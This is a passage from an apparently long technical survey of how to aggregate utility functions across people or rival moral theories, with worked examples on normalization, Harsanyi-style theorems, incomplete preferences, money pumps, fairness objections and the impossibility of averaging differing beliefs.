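Riedener responds by widening the set of gambles. His gambles assign probabilities to pairs of a theory being true and an outcome occurring. He assumes that the overall ranking of these gambles and each theory's own ranking of lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He also assumes the Pareto condition across theories for any two gambles that give the theories the same probabilities. It follows that the overall ranking can be represented by the expected value of a utility function u(i, x) on theory–outcome pairs. For each fixed theory i, the expected value of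 u(i, x) also represents that theory's ranking of lotteries.

This function is unique up to one change of zero and unit for all the pairs together, so we can't rescale one theory alone. This is because some of the gambles have outcomes that depend on which theory is true. Riedener imagines a demon who knows the true theory and builds a button that helps an animal if one theory is true and a person if the other is. He concedes that no practical option looks like this, but such gambles let us vary what one theory evaluates while holding the others fixed. The weights are therefore unique even when two theories have identical rankings. Since each gamble's description includes the theories' probabilities, we can divide a theory's weight by its probability to get its scale.

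The axioms exclude some natural alternatives to taking an expected value, such as following the most probable theory. Suppose a theory with probability 0.6 ranks two options equally and a theory with probability 0.4 ranks the first higher. The Pareto condition requires the agent to prefer the first, but an agent who follows the most probable theory would be indifferent. The agent could use the second theory to break ties, but then its ranking would no longer satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

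Another alternative is caution about which theory is true. Suppose two theories are equally likely, the first values x at 0 and y at 30, and the second values x at 31 and y at 0. A cautious agent might take the square root of an option's expected value on each theory and then average the two roots. On this method x scores about 2.78 and y about 2.74, but a coin toss between them scores about 3.90, because the toss is moderately good on both theories. Ranking the toss above x violates independence, which requires a toss between x and something worse to rank below x. This could count against the agent or against independence, and Riedener grants that people have used such examples both ways.

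Riedener's axioms don't tell an agent which conversion factors to use, because any positive values of kᵢ satisfy them. He stipulates that calling two differences in value on different theories equal means that they count equally in the overall ranking. An agent can therefore work out the factors from an overall ranking it already has, but if it needs the factors to build that ranking, it must get them elsewhere.

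### Normalization by range and by variance

A normalization rule sets the scale of each utility function using the function's own values. Range normalization rescales every function so that its best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Variance normalization divides every function by its standard deviation across the outcomes, so that each has a variance of 1. Both rules treat the candidates alike, but they can lead to different choices.

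Suppose there are three outcomes, with u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 0.5), and the hypotheses have probabilities 0.52 and 0.48. Both functions already run from 0 to 1, so range normalization doesn't change them. Their standard deviations are about 0.471 and 0.408, with the three outcomes weighted equally.

| Normalization | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
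| Variance | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Range normalization selects the first outcome, and variance normalization selects the second. The second hypothesis places one outcome halfway between its extremes, which lowers the standard deviation of its utilities. Variance normalization divides by this standard deviation, so the second hypothesis gets more influence.

The range rule is sensitive to options that nobody would choose, an observation that *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces to the economist Kenneth Arrow. For example, we can add a fourth outcome with utilities of −1 and 0, which is no better than any of the others on either hypothesis. The first function's range is now 2, so its utilities for the original outcomes become 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first outcome still scores 0.52, but the second rises to 0.74 and wins.

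The variance rule depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose we list the second outcome twice, as two versions that differ in some detail that doesn't affect their utility under either hypothesis. The standard deviations become about 0.433 and 0.415, and the first outcome now scores higher than either version of the second, 1.20 to 1.16. We could use some other measure of the outcomes' importance instead of counting them, but someone would have to choose that measure.

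A more basic problem is that both rules give every hypothesis equal stakes, even when the hypotheses imply that the stakes differ. In the pill example, relieving the woman was worth 1 and relieving the donkey 5θ. If a donkey's pain is equally likely to count fully (θ = 1) or not at all (θ = 0), helping the donkey has an expected value of 2.5 and helping the woman 1. Range normalization divides every value on the θ = 1 hypothesis by 5, because more is at stake on it, and helping the woman then comes out ahead, 0.6 to 0.5. Curing the woman's headache was worth 1 on both hypotheses, but after normalization it is worth 0.2 on one and 1 on the other.

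### Axioms that select the weights

Equalizing the stakes makes more sense when the utility functions belong to different people, since we might want to stop anyone from gaining influence by having, or reporting, stronger preferences. Relative utilitarianism does this by scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them with equal weights. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for it in 1999, and Peitler and Schlag give a simpler derivation.

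No aggregation rule can satisfy all of the following conditions. The aggregator's ranking must obey the expected-utility axioms and strong Pareto. It must also be anonymous, so swapping preferences between people leaves it unchanged. The other two conditions limit the information the aggregator may use. Its ranking of the options on a menu must not depend on people's preferences about options outside the menu, and removing an option must not change how it ranks the rest.

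Peitler and Schlag use an example from David Pearce to argue against ignoring outside options. Four of five children prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If we look only at preferences between x and y, x wins by four to one. The aggregator can discover how little the four have at stake only by considering other outcomes, such as one of the four dying.

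So Peitler and Schlag let outside options affect the ranking, except when every person is indifferent between the outside option and some lottery over the remaining options. An option inside everyone's existing range can't affect the ranking, so only each person's best and worst outcomes set the scale. With n people and at least 2n + 4 alternatives, the only rule that satisfies the revised conditions is the equal-weight sum of people's utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1 over all the alternatives. Keeping the ban on outside information and relaxing the rule about removing options instead gives the menu-dependent version described earlier.

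Amartya Sen had objected that Harsanyi's weights might change with the utility functions, in which case the formula would not be a utilitarian rule. In 1994 Mongin responded by considering rules that assign a ranking to every possible list of utility functions. He assumed Pareto indifference and the expected-utility axioms, and he required the ranking of two options to depend only on the utilities that the candidate functions assign to those two. Given at least three outcomes, the same weights must then apply to every list, and they are unique up to a common factor. If the rule is also anonymous and satisfies strong Pareto, the weights are equal and positive.

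This result depends on the utility numbers themselves, not just the preferences they represent. Mongin's rule can change its ranking when one candidate's utilities double, even though that candidate's preferences stay the same. He also proved that if we forbid such changes while keeping strong Pareto and the restriction to two options at a time, one candidate becomes a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. To see why, suppose two candidates both have positive weight, and p beats q because candidate 1's gain outweighs candidate 2's loss. If we multiply candidate 2's utilities by a large enough number, q wins, though neither candidate's preferences have changed. Peitler and Schlag avoid dictatorship without assuming that utility units are meaningful, by letting the aggregator consider outside options.

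Mongin found that if only the utility numbers matter, the independence axiom for the aggregator is equivalent to treating units as comparable between candidates. d'Aspremont and Mongin obtain the same equivalence when preferences stay fixed and only their numerical representation varies. So we can't use these theorems to show a skeptic that utilities are comparable, because anyone who accepts the premises has already accepted that they are.

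Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, also derive weights from axioms, but start from groups of candidates. They suppose that every group has its own aggregate ranking. If two groups with no members in common both rank one option at least as high as another, the combined group must do so too, and its preference must be strict if either group's is. If the scales are fixed by a comparison on which all candidates agree, and the candidates are varied enough, each candidate has one positive weight that stays the same in every group. The axioms allow any positive weights.

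Anonymity makes the weights equal in both Mongin's result and Peitler and Schlag's, but it is much less attractive when the candidates are hypotheses. Two people with the same preferences still count as two. But if a philosopher splits one theory into two versions that rank everything alike, a rule with equal weights doubles the theory's influence even though its total probability hasn't changed.

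### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Harsanyi wanted his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of well-being. Sen objected that the theorem yields "only linearity". The numbers it adds come from preferences over lotteries, and the axioms don't imply that those numbers measure well-being.

Suppose each person's well-being in the running example is the square of the utility we gave. Then x gives one person 100 units of well-being and the other none, while z gives each person 36. A utilitarian prefers x, because total well-being is 100 under x and 72 under z. But the equal-weight sum of utilities is higher for z, by 12 to 10. Utility is the square root of well-being here, so gains count for less the better off a person is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that adding such utilities gives prioritarianism, the view that benefits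 to worse-off people matter more.

Weymark raised a related objection, which Fleurbaey and Mongin separate from Sen's. Other scores besides expected utilities also put lotteries in the right order. If we scored the lotteries above by the squares of their expected utilities, vᵢ = uᵢ², the aggregator's formula would be √v₁ + √v₂ rather than a sum of the scores. On this view, the linear formula reflects our choice of scores and has no ethical significance.

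One reply is to assume that a lottery is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome, admit that this looks implausible at first, because it implies that a coin toss between doubling your well-being and losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have. But well-being may have no definite quantity before we choose how to measure it, just as a box "twice the size" of another might have twice the volume or twice the side length. Broome proposes defining quantities of well-being by expected utility, and Greaves argues that this is a plausible way to settle something otherwise indeterminate.

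Utilities derived from lotteries need not match ratings obtained in other ways. For example, health economists sometimes rate a condition by how many years in it would be as good as one year in a good state. Mongin thought in 1994 that only a normative claim could link the two kinds of measure, since logic doesn't link them and the experimental evidence was mostly against a link.

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without assuming from the start that utility measures well-being. They begin with a classical utilitarian who already has a well-being number wᵢ for each person i in each sure outcome and ranks sure outcomes by the sum of these numbers. They assume only that wᵢ orders those outcomes as person i does, so that person i's lottery utility is gᵢ(wᵢ) for some increasing function gᵢ. They also assume, crucially, that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while obeying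 the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's own lottery utility is then a weighted sum of the gᵢ(wᵢ), up to a constant that we can ignore. It must also order sure outcomes by total well-being, so it equals f(w₁ + … + wₙ) for some increasing f. Therefore

f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = b₁g₁(w₁) + … + bₙgₙ(wₙ).

If the functions are continuous and people's well-being can vary independently, only straight lines satisfy this equation. The reason is easiest to see with smooth functions, where a slight rise in w₁ changes the left side at a rate that depends on the total and the right side at a rate that depends on w₁ alone. The two rates can agree everywhere only if they are constant. So each person's lottery utility is their well-being, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and any aggregator that meets Harsanyi's conditions must maximize a weighted sum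 of well-being. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge is a weakness from a utilitarian perspective.

This argument shows that utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries can't also hold that people should be cautious about their own well-being. It is weaker against prioritarians, who can accept the same conditions and deny that the utilitarian ranking extends to lotteries in the required way. If utility is the square root of well-being, no such extension exists, and prioritarians will see that as a problem for utilitarianism.

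Caradonna and Raines find that, for sufficiently varied expected-utility preferences, essentially the only scores with a common unit are the usual expected utilities and their normalized logarithms. So the choice of scores is less arbitrary than Weymark supposed, at least for someone who wants to compare differences between people. But they don't claim that their units measure what anyone feels, so Sen's objection remains.

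### The same objection to hypotheses

A theory of value can also have a gap between its utilities and the values it assigns. Riedener considers a theory that ranks lotteries by the expected square root of value. On this theory, a coin toss between outcomes worth 4 and 0 is exactly as good as a certain outcome worth 1. A rise from 1 to 4 therefore counts the same as a rise from 0 to 1, although it is three times as large. Riedener removes the gap by stipulating that two differences in value are equal if they count equally in the theory's ranking of lotteries.

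The stipulation is easier to accept for theories than for people. Sen could compare Harsanyi's formula with an older doctrine, the sum of well-being, but there is no established doctrine of adding up value across rival theories that the formula could fail to match. An agent certain of the square-root theory should also rank lotteries as the theory does, whatever we call the numbers. Finally, there are fewer rival measures for theories. We could measure a person's well-being by trading off years of life, but Riedener notes that to compare theories this way, we would have to imagine different theories being true at different times.

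The objection still matters for the conversion factors. Suppose two theories agree that an outcome's value is the number of lives saved, but one ranks lotteries by the expected number and the other by the expected square root of that number. They then disagree only about risk. We might put them on a common scale by matching their utilities for saving one life, which gives a conversion factor of 1. If we match them at 100 lives instead, the square-root theory needs a factor of 10, because its utility for 100 lives is 10. No single factor makes their utilities match for every outcome, even though the theories agree about each outcome's value.

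## Declining to fix the weights

An agent that finds no good reason for any particular weights could decline to choose them. Harsanyi's theorem would then not apply, because it assumes a complete expected-utility ranking. The agent could give up completeness and leave some options unranked, or keep a complete ranking and give up independence.

### Ranking with a set of utility functions

An agent with incomplete preferences can use a set of utility functions instead of one. It ranks p at least as high as q when p has at least as much expected utility as q under every function in the set, and it leaves the pair unranked when p has more under one function and q has more under another. The unanimity order is such a ranking, where the set is the candidate utility functions.

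If a ranking of lotteries is transitive, satisfies independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, and ranks every lottery at least as high as itself, then some set of utility functions represents it. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, credit this general result to Shapley and Baucells (1998) and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). The ranking is complete exactly when a single function is enough.

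An agent can also limit the weights to a range without fixing them. Suppose it decides that the ratio of candidate 1's weight to candidate 2's lies between 4:5 and 5:4. With weights of 5 and 4, the outcomes x, y and z from the running example score 50, 40 and 54. With weights of 4 and 5, they score 40, 50 and 54. The agent can therefore rank z above both x and y, which the unanimity order does not do, while leaving x and y unranked relative to each other.

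Danan and colleagues let the people whom the aggregator serves have incomplete rankings too. People may be unable to compare some options, or an observer may learn only part of their preferences from their choices. Each person then contributes a set of candidate utility functions. Under semistrong Pareto, every function in the aggregator's set is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with non-negative weights, plus a constant.

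A working version of the paper, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), sketches a short proof for the case where each person's set consists of finitely many functions and their mixtures. We replace each person with artificial people, one for each of those functions. The artificial people have complete rankings, and they all rank p at least as high as q exactly when the real people do. Each function in the aggregator's set therefore obeys semistrong Pareto toward the artificial people, so by Harsanyi's theorem it is a non-negative weighted sum of their functions. Averaging the terms from the same real person leaves one function per person. If a person's set can't be generated from finitely many functions, an aggregator's function may be only a limit of such sums, as happened earlier with infinitely many candidates.

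The weights can vary with the functions they multiply. In one example, person 1 has a single utility function and person 2 has two, along with their mixtures. In one of the aggregator's functions, person 1's function has a weight of 3/4 and person 2's first function has a weight of 1/4. In another, person 1's function has a weight of 1/4 and person 2's second function has a weight of 3/4. No single list of weights describes this aggregator, because person 2's weight depends on which of her utility functions is used. If we assume only Pareto indifference, two of a person's functions can even appear in the same sum, one added and the other subtracted.

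### Agreement that involves indecision

Semistrong Pareto lets the aggregator ignore some of what people agree on. Suppose person 1's only utility function is u₁, so he prefers x to y, while person 2 has both u₁ and u₂ and can't compare x and y. Neither thinks y is at least as good as x. The aggregator may still use 0.1u₁ + u₂, which scores y ten times as high as x.

Kurata and Nakamura rule this out in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* with a condition they call Pareto\*, under which the aggregator must not rank p at least as high as q if nobody does. They assume that there is a pair of outcomes where the first is better than the second on every function that anyone has. This would hold here if we added an outcome worth 0 on both functions, since z is worth more than 0 on both.

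Their theorem is that however we pick one function from each person's set, the aggregator's set must contain a weighted sum of those functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. If we pick u₁ for both people in the example, the aggregator's set must contain u₁ itself, up to a change of zero and unit, so the aggregator can no longer rank y at least as high as x. The 2015 theorem restricts which functions the aggregator may use, while this one requires it to include certain functions.

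Semistrong Pareto and Pareto\* together restore a property that the 2015 result had lost. If every candidate is the same function, Harsanyi's aggregator must use that function. But if everyone has the same set of functions, semistrong Pareto alone allows the aggregator to keep only a small part of that set. With both conditions, the aggregator's set must match the shared one.

Pareto\* can also rule out a complete ranking. If everyone's set contains both u₁ and u₂, the aggregator must include both, so it can't rank x against y. Someone who wants the aggregator to reach decisions that people can't reach themselves will find Pareto\* too strong. Kurata and Nakamura also consider a weaker condition, which only forbids the aggregator from ranking q at least as high as p when everyone prefers p to q. With suitably chosen sets, the aggregator satisfies this condition as long as one of its functions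 is a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set.

### A losing sequence of swaps

An incomplete ranking doesn't determine which option the agent should choose from an unranked pair. Suppose the agent accepts any swap unless both candidates rank the new option lower. It starts with x, which has utilities (10, 0) under the two candidates, and someone offers it y, with utilities (0, 10). Candidate 2 ranks y higher, so the agent accepts. Someone then offers it a slightly worse version of x, with utilities (9, 0). Candidate 1 ranks this above y, so the agent accepts again. It now holds an option that is worse than x under candidate 1 and no better under candidate 2.

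The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a sequence of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The loss could be much larger, since candidate 1 would prefer even (1, 0) to y. Narrowing the range of weights limits the loss. If the agent keeps the ratio of the weights between 4:5 and 5:4, it will still swap x for y and y for (9, 0), but it will refuse to swap y for (8, 0), because y does at least as well on every weighting in the range.

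The agent can avoid a loss, because its ranking allows it to refuse either swap. If it accepts the first and refuses the second, the other party has merely traded y for x. As Gustafsson admits, this makes the sequence a poor way to exploit anyone. He still thinks an agent that knows both swaps are coming and accepts them acts irrationally, because it ends up worse off than if it had kept what it started with.

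One reply, proposed in the 2023 forum post *There are no coherence theorems*, is that an agent should never choose an option that it ranks below one it previously turned down. After giving up x, the agent would refuse (9, 0) and keep y. *There are no coherence theorems* also argues that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. The policy could do so only by ruling out an option and leaving the agent with a worse one. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than the one the agent had turned down earlier, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned it down.

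Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. By the second swap, x is gone, and he regards the earlier chance to keep it as a sunk cost. An agent that had started with y would be free to accept (9, 0), and he sees no reason why an agent that swapped x for y should be less free to do so. He concludes that the first swap must be the mistake. A cautious agent should refuse to give up x if it might then reasonably choose something worse than x and could not reach anything better.

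He then constructs a sequence in which this caution causes the loss. In our numbers, the agent holds x, worth (10, 0), and will be offered (9, 0), (8, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 9) in turn, stopping as soon as it accepts one. We can work backward from the last offer.

- At the fourth offer, x and (0, 9) are unranked, so the agent might choose either.
- At the third, refusing (0, 10) might therefore lead to (0, 9), which is worse, and can't lead to anything better than (0, 10). The cautious agent accepts.
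- At the second, the choice is effectively between (8, 0) and (0, 10). These are unranked, so the agent might take (8, 0).
- At the first, refusing (9, 0) might lead to (8, 0) and can't lead to anything better than (9, 0). The cautious agent accepts.

It ends up with (9, 0), although it could have kept x by refusing everything. But an agent that remembers which options it has declined avoids this. Once it has refused (9, 0), it won't take (8, 0), and once it has refused (0, 10), it won't take (0, 9). Refusing the first offer can then lead only to x or y, so caution is no longer a reason to accept it.

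The disagreement is therefore about whether declined options may affect later choices. Gustafsson wants to show that rational preferences are complete, and he can object that a rational agent has no reason to follow the policy. But the forum post is about whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, so its argument requires only that a system could follow the policy and would avoid losses by doing so. An aggregator is in a similar position, since its ranking leaves the choice between y and (9, 0) open and a record of past options seems as good a way to settle it as any.

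Remembering rejected offers does not always prevent a loss when chance determines which choice the agent faces. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it will choose between (10, 0) and (0, 8) or between (8, 0) and (0, 10). The options within each pair are unranked, so the agent might choose (0, 8) from the first and (8, 0) from the second. Before the toss, these choices have expected utilities (4, 4), while the opposite choices would give (5, 5). Memory doesn't help here because the agent has not rejected any earlier offer. To avoid the loss, it must compare whole plans before the toss and keep to the one it picks.

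The agent could instead move only when a swap is a unanimous improvement. It then can't lose through a sequence of swaps, because no swap it accepts lowers any candidate's utility. But an agent that starts with either x or y will refuse z, worth (6, 6), because the swap would lower the utility of the candidate that does well from the starting point. The agent therefore keeps whichever option it happened to have first. Narrowing the range of weights helps here as well, since an agent that keeps the ratio between 4:5 and 5:4 will move from x to z.

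Any fixed positive weights, even arbitrary ones, would prevent both the loss and the paralysis. They would also be easy to use. Gustafsson points out that completeness doesn't require an agent to store an opinion about every pair of options, any more than a calculator has to store every sum. The agent only needs a procedure for comparing a pair when it comes up, and a weighted sum is such a procedure. The drawback is that the agent must trade the candidates off against each other at a rate it has no grounds for.

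### Maximin and the argument from fairness

Maximin ranks every pair of options without choosing a rate of exchange. It scores each option by the lowest utility that any candidate assigns to it. If we apply it to expected utilities, x and y score 0, the coin toss between them scores 5, and z scores 6. This violates independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between x and y to be indifferent between either of them and the toss, whereas maximin ranks the toss higher.

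Maximin needs more information about how the candidates compare than a weighted sum does. Adding 20 to all of candidate 1's utilities wouldn't change a weighted sum's ranking, but under maximin, candidate 2's utility would then always be the lower one, so y, the option it ranks highest, would come first. An agent that can't compare the candidates' units therefore has even less reason to use maximin, which requires a common zero as well. Maximin also violates strong Pareto, because it ranks (10, 3) and (3, 3) equally.

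When the candidates are people, one argument for preferring the toss is fairness. The economist Peter Diamond made this argument against Harsanyi in 1967, and *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates his example. A government can give an indivisible good to the first of two identical people, or it can toss a coin to decide which of them gets it. If it cares equally about both people and satisfies independence, it must be indifferent between these policies. Many people would prefer the toss because it gives both a fair chance.

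Courts have taken the same view. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, which he thought was the fairest method and the only way to guard against partiality. Guarding against partiality is a reason to use lotteries even if one doesn't think a fair chance has value in itself.

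Harsanyi replied that even if randomness made an allocation fairer, accidents of birth and life history already supply plenty of it. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people would think it an improvement to reassign everyone's genes at random. A related objection is that the argument for tossing the coin applies again after every toss. Once the coin has picked the first person, the government could give him the good or toss again, and the same reasoning favors tossing again.

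Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss changes the situation, since both people have now had their chance. Their example is a society that ranks plans by the product of two people's expected utilities. The society has one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 7, and the product is 49.

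Suppose person 1 wins the toss. Keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving all the money to person 2 gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a society that simply reapplied its rule would break its promise. Epstein and Segal's society also counts the utility each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for person 1 and 12 for person 2. Adding these amounts makes the products 14 × 14 = 196 for the plan and 12 × 15 = 180 for the alternative, so the society keeps to the plan.

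Gustafsson rejects the same reliance on lost possibilities in the case of swaps. This reliance also lets Epstein and Segal reply, about genes, that another lottery need not make things fairer if nature's lottery already gave everyone a fair chance. But their model doesn't specify when the history begins or how much each person counts at that point, so we can't use it to determine whether nature's lottery was enough.

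They also characterize a family of rules that favor tossing a coin. They replace independence with two conditions on options p and q that the aggregator ranks equally. The first is weaker than independence: a gamble with a 0.7 chance of p and a 0.3 chance of q, for example, must rank equally with the gamble that reverses those chances. The second contradicts independence: if some people prefer p and others prefer q, an even toss between them must rank above both. Given strong Pareto and continuity, the aggregator must then use a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people with non-negative utilities, one example is

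W = A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with A between 0 and 1.

With A = 0.5, x and y score 50, the toss scores 75 and z scores 108. As A approaches 1, W approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks options the same way as the plain sum.

Other nonlinear rules also favor the toss over x. Mongin and Pivato describe one that averages the minimum and the sum of people's utilities, and another that transforms each person's expected utility before adding. If the transformation is a square root, x scores about 3.2, the toss 4.5 and z 4.9. Unlike maximin, the second rule lets us decide trade-offs among some people without knowing how well off the rest are.

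An aggregator may be able to accept Diamond's point and keep independence. Karni's *Social welfare functions and fairness* (1996) includes the fairness of the procedure in the description of each outcome. "The first person gets the good after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the first person gets the good by decree". If losing a fair toss is worth 1 to the loser and losing by decree is worth 0, the equal-weight sum is 11 with the toss and 10 without it. The aggregator favors the toss because the people care about fair procedures. If they don't, this approach gives it no reason to toss the coin.

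### Ex ante and ex post rules

The version of maximin above is ex ante, because it takes each candidate's expected utility and then finds the lower of the two. An ex post version finds the lower utility in each outcome and then takes the expected value. The table compares the two versions on four options, and the last column averages their scores.

| Option | Ex ante | Ex post | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
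| x, worth (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 5) for certain | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ex post rule scores each outcome and maximizes the expected score, so it satisfies independence. It violates Pareto indifference here, as it did in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Each candidate assigns the same expected utility to the last three options, but the rule ranks the first toss below the other two. It even ranks (4, 4) for certain above that toss, though both candidates rank the toss higher. Harsanyi thought that anyone who found the weighted sum not egalitarian enough should keep the axioms of rational choice and give up the sum's link to individual preferences, as this rule does.

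But the ex post rule doesn't answer Diamond's objection, because it scores the first toss no higher than x. The ex ante rule ranks the first toss above x, but it treats the two tosses as equally good, even though the first is certain to leave the candidates far apart and the second is certain to leave them equal. Mongin and Pivato describe this as a general conflict between ex ante and ex post forms of egalitarianism.

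Averaging the two scores gives some weight to both concerns. The averaged rule ranks the first toss above x, because the toss gives both candidates a chance, and below the second toss, because the first toss's result will be unequal. But it violates independence by ranking the first toss above both x and y, and Pareto indifference by ranking the two tosses differently.

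## Why candidates with different beliefs cannot be averaged

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the candidates share the same probabilities. Without that assumption, each candidate has its own probability function Pᵢ over states of the world and utility function uᵢ over outcomes, and it ranks acts by subjective expected utility. An act, in Savage's terminology, is an option that assigns an outcome to each state. The aggregator needs one probability function and one utility function of its own to rank acts in the same way. Averaging the candidates' functions to get them can overturn a unanimous preference, and so can almost any other compromise.

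Suppose candidate 1 gives event E a probability of 0.8 and assigns utilities of 1 to outcome c and 0 to outcome c′. Candidate 2 gives E a probability of 0.2 and assigns utilities of 0 to c and 1 to c′. Act a yields c if E occurs and c′ otherwise, while act b does the reverse. Both candidates prefer a, with an expected utility of 0.8 against 0.2 for b, because each gives a probability of 0.8 to a yielding the outcome to which it assigns utility 1.

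Let the aggregator give E a probability of p, and let it put weight w on candidate 1's utilities and 1 − w on candidate 2's. Then

U(a) − U(b) = (2p − 1)(2w − 1).

This is positive only if p and w are both above one half or both below it. The aggregator therefore prefers a only if it gives more weight to the same candidate on both facts and values. If it weights the candidates equally on either one, it is indifferent between a and b. If it gives more weight to candidate 1 on the facts and candidate 2 on the values, say with p = 0.6 and w = 0.4, it prefers b, even though both candidates prefer a.

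Leaning the same way on both questions isn't enough, either. An aggregator with p = w = 0.6 prefers a to b, but it goes wrong on some other acts. Let f give a 0.4 chance of c if E occurs, and c′ in every other case. Let g give a 0.8 chance of c if E does not occur, and c′ in every other case. Both candidates prefer f, candidate 1 by 0.32 to 0.16 and candidate 2 by 0.92 to 0.36, but the aggregator prefers g by 0.464 to 0.448.

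The candidates' beliefs don't have to be this far apart. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, points out that in Savage's theory any difference in beliefs yields an event like E, because we can divide events as finely as we like. For example, suppose two candidates give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and both give an unrelated spinner a 0.6 chance of landing on red. They then give "rain and red" probabilities of 0.54 and 0.48. If we take this event as E and keep the same utilities, both candidates again prefer a, the first by 0.54 to 0.46 and the second by 0.52 to 0.48.

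### Averaging before or after multiplying

Averaging can also reverse a unanimous preference outright. Howard Raiffa gave an example in 1968, which Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, adapts. Alice gives state s₁ a probability of 0.2 and state s₂ 0.8, while Bob gives them 0.7 and 0.3. They assign these utilities to two acts:

| | Alice, s₁ | Alice, s₂ | Bob, s₁ | Bob, s₂ | Average, s₁ | Average, s₂ |
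|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Second act | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the second act. For Alice, its expected utility is 5.0, against 4.4 for the first act, and for Bob it is 6.9 against 4.1. But if we average their probabilities (to 0.45 and 0.55) and their utilities, the first act has the higher expected utility, 6 against 4.45.

If we average Alice's and Bob's expected utilities instead, the second act has the higher average, 5.95 to 4.25. The two methods differ because the average of products is not generally the product of the averages. Most of Bob's expected utility for the second act comes from s₁, which he thinks likely and in which he rates the act highly. Averaging the probabilities and utilities separately ignores the fact that this high probability and high utility both belong to Bob.

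### Weights that differ from state to state

Averaging expected utilities works because Harsanyi's theorem still applies to acts. This is easiest to see in the setting Anscombe and Aumann introduced in 1963, where an act assigns a lottery to each state, as a bet on a horse race would if it paid out in roulette tickets. We can mix two acts by mixing their lotteries in each state, and expected utility preserves these mixtures as it does for lotteries. Under Pareto indifference, the aggregator's expected utility for acts must therefore be a weighted sum of the candidates' expected utilities, with weights w₁, …, wₘ, plus a constant.

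To see what this implies for a single state, set every utility function to 0 at some reference outcome, which changes no preferences. Then consider the act that yields outcome x in state s and the reference outcome in every other state. If the aggregator has a probability function P and a utility function u, its value for this act is

P(s)u(x) = w₁P₁(s)u₁(x) + … + wₘPₘ(s)uₘ(x).

In state s, candidate i's utility function has weight wᵢPᵢ(s), so each candidate has more influence over what happens in the states it considers likely. In sequential choice, these products also make the weights shift as evidence comes in.

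In the first example, equal values of wᵢ give the candidates weights in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 if E occurs and 0.2 to 0.8 if it does not. The aggregator then scores c at 0.8 and c′ at 0.2 in E, and the reverse outside it. These scores give the right verdict on a and b, but no single utility function over outcomes can represent them, because c ranks above c′ in E and below it otherwise.

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, proves that the difficulty is general. An act that yields x in every state is worth u(x) to the aggregator and uᵢ(x) to candidate i, so u = w₁u₁ + … + wₘuₘ. If we substitute this into the equation above, we get

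w₁[P(s) − P₁(s)]u₁(x) + … + wₘ[P(s) − Pₘ(s)]uₘ(x) = 0

for every state s and every outcome x. Suppose the candidates' utility functions are affinely independent, so that none can be built from the others. Then the equation can hold only if every multiplier is zero, which means that every candidate with a non-zero weight has exactly the aggregator's probabilities. If no two candidates have the same probabilities, only one of them can have any weight at all.

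The first example shows why the independence assumption matters. With only two outcomes, u₂ = 1 − u₁, so the utility functions are not affinely independent, and some aggregators give weight to both candidates. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1, the aggregator scores c above c′ by 0.78 in E and by 0.12 outside it. We can represent this by a utility function that favors c and a probability for E of 0.78/0.90, or about 0.87. This is hardly a compromise, because the aggregator ranks the outcomes as candidate 1 does and assigns E a higher probability than candidate 1 does.

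Adding a third outcome, d, rules out even this possibility. Suppose d is worth 0.6 to both candidates, as z was in the running example, though on a larger scale there. With the same weights, d lies about 61% of the way from c′ to c on the aggregator's scale in E, but about 73% of the way outside E. A single utility function could work in both states only if these positions matched.

### The impossibility theorems

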